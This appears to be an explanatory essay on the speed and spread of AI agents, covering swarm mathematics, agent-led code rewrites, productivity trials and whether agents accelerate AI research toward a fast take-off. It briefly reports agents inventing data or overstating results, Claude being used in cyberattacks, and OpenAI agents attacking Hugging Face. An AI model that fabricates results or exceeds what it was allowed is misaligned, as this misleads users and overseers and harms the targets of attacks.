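Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a swarm solved one of these problems, which are famous questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. The swarm proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time.

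OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents, running an unreleased model, found the proof in 88 hours. They wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages. If all 10,000 ran throughout, each averaged about 41 tokens a second, including time spent waiting, which is an ordinary speed for a leading model. At that speed, one agent would have taken about a century to write as much.

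Together, the agents sent about eight messages a second, far more than a person could read. But each agent sent only about three an hour, or one for every 48,000 tokens it wrote, so they seem to have done most of the work independently. Translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours.

OpenAI's staff steered the swarm. They told separate groups of agents to try to prove or disprove the result, moved agents over from other problems, and passed useful ideas between groups. They also gave the agents a solution to a related problem, the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents had found that solution in about 50 hours.

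Mathematics suits swarms of agents because only one attempt has to succeed, and a computer can check whether it did. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1%, 100 agents have a 63% chance of success. If p is one in a million, even 10,000 agents have a 1% chance. Raising p with a better model may therefore help more than adding agents.

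That fits OpenAI researcher Noam Brown's explanation of the result. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, according to Understanding AI. He thought 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't tested this because large runs are expensive. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that this run cost millions of dollars.

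In September, researchers at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley reported more direct evidence against Naam's view. Teams of agents beat single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and computing power, and on one task only the team finished. Understanding AI notes that teams helped most on long tasks where they could check their progress, but the study covered only a few examples.

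Agents may also improve at teamwork. OpenAI now trains some models together and gives them tools to message each other. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, a management teacher admits wrongly expecting that people would need to design organisations for agents. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and divided themselves into teams without being told to.

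Naam's conclusion is reasonable as a claim about ability, but it matters less when there is a deadline. If a company has two hours to repair its network before customers lose service, ten agents that could find the fault by the next morning would be too slow.

### Which decisions each method speeds up

Scripts suit large numbers of similar cases that an agent can describe in advance, preferably where someone can undo mistakes. They can also speed up an agent's reaction to an event it has foreseen. A small model suits urgent choices that vary from case to case but don't require much thought, such as a move in a fighting game. Extra copies suit separate jobs and searches for an answer that is easy to check.

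None of these methods helps much with a single unfamiliar decision that takes a long chain of reasoning, such as whether a hospital should disconnect its computers during a suspected attack. A script has no rule for it, a small model may get it wrong, and extra agents can investigate different possibilities but must still agree on an answer.

For routine work, running agents in parallel multiplies the speed gained from scripts. If 100 agents each spend a minute writing a script that makes 10,000 changes in 10 seconds, together they make a million changes in 70 seconds, provided the systems they act on can keep up.

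## How quickly agent action is growing in actual use

Few organisations have a million changes to make, and fewer would let agents make them unsupervised. Actual growth in agent action depends on how much faster agents do each task, how many agents people run, and how much work they finish. Researchers have measured speed per task most carefully. Counts of agents come mainly from the companies that sell them, and the most detailed accounts of finished work come from software development.

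### Timing agents and people on the same work

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, hired 48 people through the freelance site Upwork, three for each of 16 jobs. The jobs included predicting share prices, checking attendance records and designing a company's web page. The researchers gave the same jobs to four agent systems, which took 88.3% to 96.6% less time than the hired workers took on average, making the agents roughly 9 to 29 times as fast. The agents also cost at least 90% less.

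But the agents' work was worse, and the comparison measures only how long they took to deliver something, whether or not it was usable. Some agents invented data to produce a plausible result, and some looked for a different file when they couldn't read the one the user had supplied. The agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and today's models would probably do better.

The agents were faster because each of their actions did more. They averaged 34 recorded actions per job, about 29 times fewer than the 981 people averaged. Since they needed only 9 to 29 times less time, they took about as many actions per minute as people did, or fewer. But they wrote programs for nearly every job, even design work, so a single action could write a whole file, while a person's action might only type a phrase. Counting actions can therefore badly understate how much agents are doing.

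Many of the people also used AI tools. Those who fitted AI into their usual way of working became 24.3% more efficient, while those who had it do the work for them became 17.7% slower, mostly because they had to check and debug the results. At that rate, an hour's job takes about 71 minutes, even if the AI's part takes only seven minutes. People chose how to use AI, so the two groups may also have differed in skill or in the jobs they did.

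Agents' speed advantage over people seems to shrink as tasks get harder. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that in tests by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, agents often finish simple, cheap tasks faster than people but fall behind on harder ones with bigger budgets. The level of difficulty at which they fall behind is rising quickly, though. In OpenAI's own research, agents' estimated success on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026.

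### Two large rewrites in 2026

Programmers have traditionally avoided rewriting a large working program in another language because it takes a long time and users see little benefit. In 2026, several companies used agents to do this. The two best-documented cases are Bun, which runs JavaScript code, and the software that runs GitHub's Copilot agent. Both moved to Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors.

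| | Bun | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Finished Rust code | About 780,000 lines | Over 800,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| People | One engineer | One lead engineer, with teammates who reviewed the work and built connections to other software |
| Cost of AI at list prices | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Engineer's estimate without agents | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for one or two years |

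Sumner (2026) describes the first project in unusual detail in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Sumner used an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the work. After discussing with Claude for about three hours how to translate the old code, Sumner set up loops in which one agent wrote code, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents were running at once.

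The agents spent a small part of the 11 days writing the code. According to the project's log, they saved about 758,000 new lines in nine hours on 4 May, three-quarters of the number in the final change. None of it worked yet, so the agents had to fix about 16,000 errors that stopped the program from compiling, and then get it through Bun's tests, which include over a million individual checks. The program passed on all six types of computer on 14 May.

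The agents also spent much of their time not writing. They generated 690 million tokens in 11 days, or about 726 a second. Fifteen agents writing non-stop at 50 tokens a second would have produced about as much. The number of agents varied, but they also had to wait for compilers and tests, and a single slow search sometimes froze the computer's disk for minutes.

In the busiest hour the agents saved 695 sets of changes, about one every five seconds, which is too fast for anyone to review. At five seconds a line, a person would take about 1,400 hours to read the million added lines. Sumner read samples, watched how the agents worked, and changed their instructions when they repeated a mistake. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Willison (2026) found signs of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports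 Sumner's report that it was already in everyday use.

GitHub's rewrite took about nine times as long to produce a similar amount of code. The lead engineer, Stephen Toub, did about three weeks of work on it over those three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). His team replaced one component at a time and published 135 releases of the product during the rewrite, whereas Sumner replaced everything at once. The work was split into 128 separate sets of changes, with human review (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026). GitHub's approach tied the agents to the pace of a product that people were using, so slower models can't explain much of the difference.

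GitHub advertised this as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates also contributed. No person read all 800,000 lines of this program either.

Rewrites are particularly easy for agents because the old program shows what the new one should do. Engineer's Codex warns that agents may still miss behaviour that nobody wrote down, and that new products are harder because people have to find out what they want by trial and error. But agents can also build new software quickly. OpenAI describes three engineers who started with an empty project and had about a million lines of code after five months of directing agents.

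Sumner estimates that the Bun project finished about 33 times sooner than it would have with three engineers. But he also writes that the realistic alternative was not doing it at all, and Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, likewise says such a rewrite wasn't practical before agents. Both projects therefore added work that would not otherwise have happened. The speed-up is a poor measure of their value, because people had not thought the work worth a year of their time.

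### METR's trials with software developers

METR's first trial found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Yet they believed AI had made them 20% faster, as Dubach (2026) notes in a review of research on AI coding tools. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task.

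The first trial's result is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) reports on a second trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no gain.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the developers had come to depend on AI. Between 30% and 50% of them held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Others refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants ran several agents at once or did other work while they waited, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken.

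*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated from the raw data that AI sped developers up by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks they had expected to go much faster with AI. The developer who gained most was 25% faster, though the highest result among 57 people will be partly due to luck. These estimates can't account for tasks that developers never submitted.

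METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to work without AI.

| Period | Method | Estimated effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | Randomised trial, 16 developers | 19% more time |
| From August 2025 | Randomised trial, 10 of the same developers | 18% less time |
| From August 2025 | Randomised trial, 47 new developers | 4% less time |
| January 2026 | AI estimates from work logs, 7 METR staff | About 1.5 to 13 times as fast |
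| Around March 2026 | Survey, 349 technical workers | Median of 3 times as fast |

For the January figures, METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the jobs in 5,305 Claude Code logs would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The logs contain only jobs that people chose to give to an agent, and these are likely to be the jobs it does best.

The survey, by METR (2026), asked separately about speed and value. The median worker reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. People may spend the time they save on things that are now easy but were never important, such as building an elaborate dashboard. METR doubts these figures because only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and because its own staff, who know how wrong such guesses were in the first trial, reported the smallest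 gains.

All this evidence predates the model that rewrote Bun in May, and most of it concerns ordinary tasks in existing projects, where writing code is only part of the job. Dubach estimates that coding is 25% to 35% of the work of producing software. By Amdahl's law, doubling the speed of coding would make the whole process 14% to 21% faster, and making coding instantaneous would make it 33% to 54% faster. Larger gains require agents to also take over testing, review and release, as they partly did for Bun.

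### Request rates in computer security

Agents can attack computer systems very quickly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacking group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. At its busiest, the agent made thousands of requests, often several a second. People stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

Nobody could choose requests by hand at that rate. But the request rate is weak evidence of how fast the model was deciding, because one decision can start a program that sends many requests. Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check its work, much like the people in Wang and colleagues' study. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents worked at the same time, too many for one person to follow.

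### Agents for shopping and personal tasks

Consumer agents could raise the combined action rate much further because so many people might have one. OpenAI introduced its agents, called dots, in September 2026 and extended them to its $20-a-month plan on 2 December. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that over 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT, but doesn't say how many use dots. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its agent, Muse, within a month and a half. Some of them may never give the agent anything to do.

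A dot is always on and can act without a prompt, for instance by pointing out a change in the user's calendar. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that dots can also book tables, order groceries, draft emails and watch websites for updates. These are features, and neither company has published a breakdown of what its customers' agents actually do.

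OpenAI's AI agents, called dots, still can't spend money faster than people can approve it, because the user has to confirm every payment. They can pay for purchases only in the United States. OpenAI is loosening the controls on other actions. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) quotes the company as saying that dots now ask less often for permission they already have, though they still check before important actions.

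PYMNTS also reports that 62% of American consumers expect to shop with an agent at least occasionally within two years. Its chief executive thinks most of this will be a quicker form of browsing, and that letting an agent choose and pay is still a long way off for most people. If 10 million people each had an agent that took 20 actions a day, even just to browse, the total would exceed 2,000 actions a second. These numbers are hypothetical, but 10 million is only a tenth of ChatGPT's paying customers.

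### The argument that adoption will be slow

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI will change the economy over decades, however quickly the models improve, a view they call "AI as normal technology". In his slides on the argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Individuals start using them, and finally people and organisations adapt what they do. A better model speeds up the first stage directly but may do little for the last.

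Organisations adapt slowly because the benefits of a new technology often depend on rearranging work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of electricity, which took nearly 40 years to make factories much more productive because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines built around steam engines. Where mistakes can kill people, users also need evidence that a system is safe in practice, and collecting that evidence takes time. Laws and regulators often require that evidence before anyone can use the system.

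The consultancy Bain reports that a person can become productive with an AI coding tool in under a week, but that companies then get stuck because every new source of data needs another approval, nobody has budgeted for the project, and no team exists to run and inspect the agents. EY's *The AIdea of India* reports that 24% of business leaders in India said they were already deploying agents. Deploying can mean anything from a small trial to running a whole department, and both consultancies sell advice on the subject.

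Software developers have adopted AI much faster than factories adopted electric machinery. Dubach cites a survey of 121,000 developers in which 92.6% used AI coding tools at least once a month, though that includes tools that only suggest the next line. The share of code changes written by an agent is a better measure of action. According to METR, Claude Code wrote about 4% of all changes saved on GitHub by February 2026, a year after Anthropic released it. Electric machinery was far less common in factories a year after the first power station opened.

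Critics of the slow-adoption view point out that a factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild the factory, whereas a company can get agents through software it already has. OpenAI switches dots on by default for its large business customers, so a company may have to opt out if it doesn't want agents. Agents can also use websites and programs designed for people, so there is less need to redesign those first. Dots reached OpenAI's $20 plan little over two months after its more expensive plans.

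But an organisation can switch an agent on without relying on it. The approvals Bain describes mostly concern what an agent may see and do, and they still apply after the software arrives. We can tell from the default setting how many people can use an agent, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about how long organisations take to reorganise around one.

The other reply is that companies that delay will lose business to competitors. If one shop can answer customers in seconds and its rival takes a day, the rival may have to use agents before it feels ready. This is plausible, and several companies did start large rewrites within months of each other in 2026. But they may have done so because rewrites had become cheap, and there is little evidence yet that companies lose business by adopting agents late. A company can also lose customers by adopting agents too hastily, for example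 if an agent deletes their records.

The events of 2026 don't settle the matter. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* criticises people who accepted the idea because GPT-5 disappointed them, arguing that one product release shouldn't change anyone's view of the long run. The same applies to an 11-day rewrite. The evidence does show that "decades" is too slow for some kinds of software work, but the case against Narayanan and Kapoor would be stronger if hospitals, banks and courts began handing decisions to agents at a similar pace.

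### Why the pace differs between fields

Agents have spread fastest where the work is entirely digital, where software can check it, and where people can undo mistakes.

| Field | Can an agent do it all digitally? | Can software check the result? | Can people undo a mistake? | Pace so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting existing software | Yes | Largely, if good tests exist | Usually, by going back to the old version | A year's work in days or months |
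| Building new software | Yes | Only partly | Usually, before release | About a million lines in five months |
| Attacking computer systems | Yes | Often | Often not, but attackers don't mind | Several requests a second |
| Shopping and personal tasks | Partly, since goods still need delivery | Prices and dates, but not taste | Sometimes, through refunds | Millions of accounts, little data on use |
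| Decisions inside organisations | Often | Rarely | Varies | Slowed by approvals and access to data |

Being able to test its own work speeds an agent up most, because it doesn't have to wait for a person. Whether people let it act without approval depends more on whether mistakes can be undone. Sumner could merge a million lines that nobody had fully read because merging them didn't release them to users, and the old version was still available. Payments are often harder to reverse, which is one reason a person still has to click to approve them.

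Attackers don't have to care whether anyone can repair the damage, so they can run their agents without the caution that slows a company's own. A defender who waits for approval before every response could easily fall behind. Automatic defences are faster, but they can also do harm if they disconnect the wrong system.

A field's position in the table can change if people build better checks. Bun's developers had been building the program and its tests since 2021, and that work let agents replace the code in 11 days. Few hospitals or tax offices have comparable checks for their decisions.

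## Whether faster agents would speed up AI research itself

AI research has several features that helped agents spread through software development. The work is almost entirely digital, software can test many of the results, and a failed experiment usually costs only money. Unlike most other work, AI research also produces better agents. If agents speed it up, the next agents will arrive sooner and may speed it up further. Limits on agents' speed, such as slow links between chips and tools built for people, could then disappear much faster than past trends suggest.

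### The argument for a fast take-off

Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It is fast if it takes months or less, and slow if it takes many years. The argument for a fast take-off has four premises:

- Agents can do AI research, including choosing what to try next.
- They do it faster than people, or in much greater numbers.
- Their results make the next agents better, faster or cheaper to run.
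- These gains grow faster than the difficulty of finding more improvements.

If all four are true, each round of research takes less time than the one before. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than agents' ability to find them, AI research may still speed up, but it won't keep accelerating.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated speed from other kinds of ability in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten times human speed, it would do a year of human thinking in about five weeks.

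*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns the argument into a scenario with dates. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

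There is already some evidence that agents can reduce the computing time needed to train AI. Tom's Hardware describes a test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But the test has a fixed target and a clear score. Engineers have also already tuned the code that companies use for their largest training runs, so agents presumably have much less room to improve it.

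### Why speed can matter more than numbers

A simple model of research takes Ord's formula for swarms and multiplies it by the speed of each researcher:

research progress = s × N^λ

Here s is how many times faster than a person each researcher works, N is again the number of researchers, and λ is again how well they share the work. One person working at normal speed makes progress at a rate of 1.

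If λ is 0.5, 100 copies of an agent at human speed make progress 10 times as fast as one copy. Ten copies at ten times human speed make progress about 32 times as fast (10 × √10). Both teams do the same total work, but the fast team gets more than three times as far. A researcher often needs the result of one experiment to think of the next, so extra colleagues can't start on the next one early.

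In this model, s is the speed of the whole job at a given quality, including any time spent waiting for tools.

AI companies may therefore have more reason than their customers to pay for speed. Suppose a company with a fixed budget switches its agents to a fast mode that costs twice as much and makes them 2.5 times as fast. It can run only half as many agents, but with λ at 0.5 it makes 2.5 × √0.5, or about 1.8 times, as much progress. Even a mode that costs six times as much and is six times as fast would lead to about 2.4 times as much progress. These gains assume that the agents' overall working speed rises as much as their token speed.

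Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a related measure called serial labour acceleration. A fourfold acceleration means AI helps a company as much as if all its staff worked four times as fast, in meetings as well as in coding. If λ is 0.5, the company would need 16 times as many people to get the same effect by hiring. The essay, from April 2026, argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to be that useful yet.

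### How experiments limit the gain

AI researchers also have to test their ideas, usually by training models, and faster thinking doesn't make a training run finish sooner. Suppose experiments take up a share e of the time a project needs. By Amdahl's law, the project then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − e) / (s × N^λ) + e)

The table shows the speed-ups this formula gives, with λ at 0.5, for both teams of agents compared with one person at normal speed.

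| Share of time spent on experiments | 100 agents at human speed | 10 agents at 10 times human speed | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| 10% | 5.3 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

If experiments take up half of the research time, the fast team is hardly faster overall than the slow one. But the agents could also make experiments more efficient by choosing them better, trying ideas on smaller models or improving the code. When experiments take up 20% of the time, getting the same information from them twice as fast would raise the fast team's speed-up from 4.4 to 8, which is more than infinitely fast thinking could achieve alone.

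The formula assumes that every advance needs a fixed amount of experimenting, however much thought goes into it. But more thought might replace some experiments. Suppose progress were proportional to the square root of the amount of thinking multiplied by the square root of computing power. With the same chips, 32 times as much thinking would then bring about 5.7 times the progress, and 1,000 times as much would bring about 32 times. Each further gain would take more thinking than the last, but there would be no limit on how much progress could increase.

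Ege Erdil, whose formula for token speed shows why adding chips eventually slows a model down, doubts that thinking can replace many experiments. In a 2025 essay on why full automation may take decades, Erdil argues that most important software advances seem to work only at large scale, so researchers would miss them in small tests. Erdil gives only about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for even a few months while the world's stock of AI chips no more than doubles. Erdil admits that these arguments are not very strong, because nobody knows how hard a researcher's job is to automate or how far thinking can substitute for computing power and data.

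In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave some support to both sides of this question. He wrote that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in models' capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of its peak rate could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. Agents that improve algorithms would therefore be working on the main source of recent gains in capability.

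But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true, because finding a good algorithm can take many experiments before the final training run. Agents could therefore improve software quickly and still have to compete for chips to test it.

### Whether the gains outrun the difficulty

Suppose each doubling of software efficiency lets a company run twice as many agents on the same chips. If λ is 0.5, twice as many agents make research 1.41 times as fast. The next doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the last only if it requires less than 1.41 times as much research.

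Suppose also that the first doubling takes six months. At a constant pace, ten doublings would take five years. If each doubling needs 1.2 times as much research as the one before, ten take about 32 months. If each needs 1.6 times as much, they take more than nine years. A modest difference in how quickly the research gets harder therefore determines whether it speeds up or slows down.

λ matters just as much. If doubling the number of agents doubled the amount of useful research, the more difficult sequence would take only 27 months.

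Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought use this more favourable assumption in their work on a software intelligence explosion, meaning runaway progress from better software alone. Naam notes that in their illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, go further by assuming that doubling effective research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, a λ of about 1.4. For λ to exceed 1, researchers have to help each other more than they get in each other's way.

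Naam thinks the real feedback loop is much weaker, and tentatively estimates that it has only a tenth to a fifth of the strength it would need to sustain itself. He points out that OpenAI's researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that relationship were a power law, doubling the tokens would add only about 7% more experiments.

The comparison understates agents' contribution in some ways, because they use tokens for many things besides experiments, and one well-chosen experiment can be as useful as several poor ones. But it may also overstate their contribution, because OpenAI says its computing power grew over the same period, which may account for some of the extra experiments.

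Naam also argues that a loop can speed up at first and then slow down. Suppose each doubling of the number of agents adds the same amount of research, say 30% of the original rate, while each doubling of software efficiency needs 1.2 times as much research as the last. The first few doublings of efficiency each take less time than the one before. But after six, the agents do 2.8 times as much research as at the start, while the next doubling needs about three times as much, so progress is slower than when they began.

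This example counts only extra copies of one model, but successful AI research also produces better models, which might find ideas that no number of older copies would have found. Naam replies that training and longer thinking also have steeply diminishing returns, and that Anthropic says it has needed more powerful AI just to maintain its pace. It is still unclear how much a better model adds to research, but the companies have begun to measure it.

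### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether its agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and groups the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Its September analysis left out tasks with unclear outcomes. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help.

The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, and the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Rows may overlap because some are broad categories and others are narrow tasks.

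| Type of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

Agents did worst at work on the software that runs models. This work could most directly make agents faster, because that software helps determine how quickly a model generates tokens. But an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time can still be useful if a test can recognise a working solution, because four attempts could then produce at least one up to 68% of the time.

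OpenAI warns that the rise in agents' success since March may partly reflect changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Researchers may have learned which tasks agents do well, which would exaggerate the improvement. They may also have started delegating harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

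People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they described working out some ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another had the main idea alone but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

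Agents' working time grew much faster than OpenAI's measured progress. In October, agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. On OpenAI's own version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, its leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI, which created the index, estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, though the two figures cover different periods. Progress may also lag behind the work, because research done in October affects models released months later.

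Researchers value the agents highly, but not as highly as the growth in use might suggest. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. A team that lost 40% of its staff would have to grow by two-thirds to recover, and growth of that size would raise progress by about 29% if λ is 0.5. The answers also suggest that these researchers value a given share of their computing power more than the same share of their headcount.

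### Why 45 times more code is not 45 times more progress

Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Writing more code may not mean more progress, since a longer program may do no more than a shorter one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, reported an eightfold rise in code and called it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would have bothered with before, as METR found when it asked technical workers about speed and value separately.

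Writing code is also only one part of research. If a researcher spends 30% of the time on it, writing code 45 times as fast makes the whole job 1.4 times as fast. The new code then has to run on a limited number of chips. If a company can run 100 experiments a week, writing the code for 4,500 leaves most of them waiting. Researchers will pick the most promising ones, so the extra ideas still help, but less than the first 100 did.

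Anthropic has another measure that is closer to research itself. It used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast.

By the same arithmetic, handing over 50% of the work could double the speed, 90% could make it ten times as fast and 99% could make it 100 times as fast. Most of the gain would come at the end, once agents could do the last few tasks that had been limiting the overall speed. This helps explain why people who agree that today's speed-up is modest can still expect very different things in 2027. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's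 figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

That extrapolation may fail if the remaining tasks are the hardest to automate, such as deciding which line of research to pursue. OpenAI says high-level planning still accounts for a minimal share of its agents' output. Even if every task were automated, agents would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

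### An outside estimate of the speed-up

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, whose researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. They saw scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 staff. In November 2026 they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

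METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the same benchmark index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). That implies that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

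Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because they came from quick polls on the company's messaging system. The answers could still be consistent with a 1.7-fold overall gain if about 55% of the research process had not sped up at all. Or staff may have overestimated their gains, as the developers did in METR's first trial.

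A benchmark index could exaggerate the acceleration, since it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, a new method that can raise the pace without help from agents. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. With only a year of faster progress, it's hard to distinguish one big improvement from a feedback loop that will keep getting stronger.

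METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This is evidence against Erdil's position, but METR changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation and isn't confident in its conclusion. It also found that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision by arguing that explaining what drives the speed-up would help others go faster too. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic's complaint that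 the report is "missing too much", and notes that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

### The forecasts after METR's report

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a 1.7-fold speed-up put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. By their rough definition, this is when a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI.

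The group had changed its views before, but by less. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that date to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier.

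Their favourite method at that point was to estimate how much AI speeds up coding, subtract 1, and assume that the remainder keeps doubling. If the speed-up is now 1.5 and the remainder doubles every six months, the speed-up reaches 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after 18 months. The result depends heavily on the starting point. With the same method and doubling time, going from METR's low estimate of 1.3 for Anthropic's overall progress to its high estimate of 3 would take nearly three doublings, or more than 16 months.

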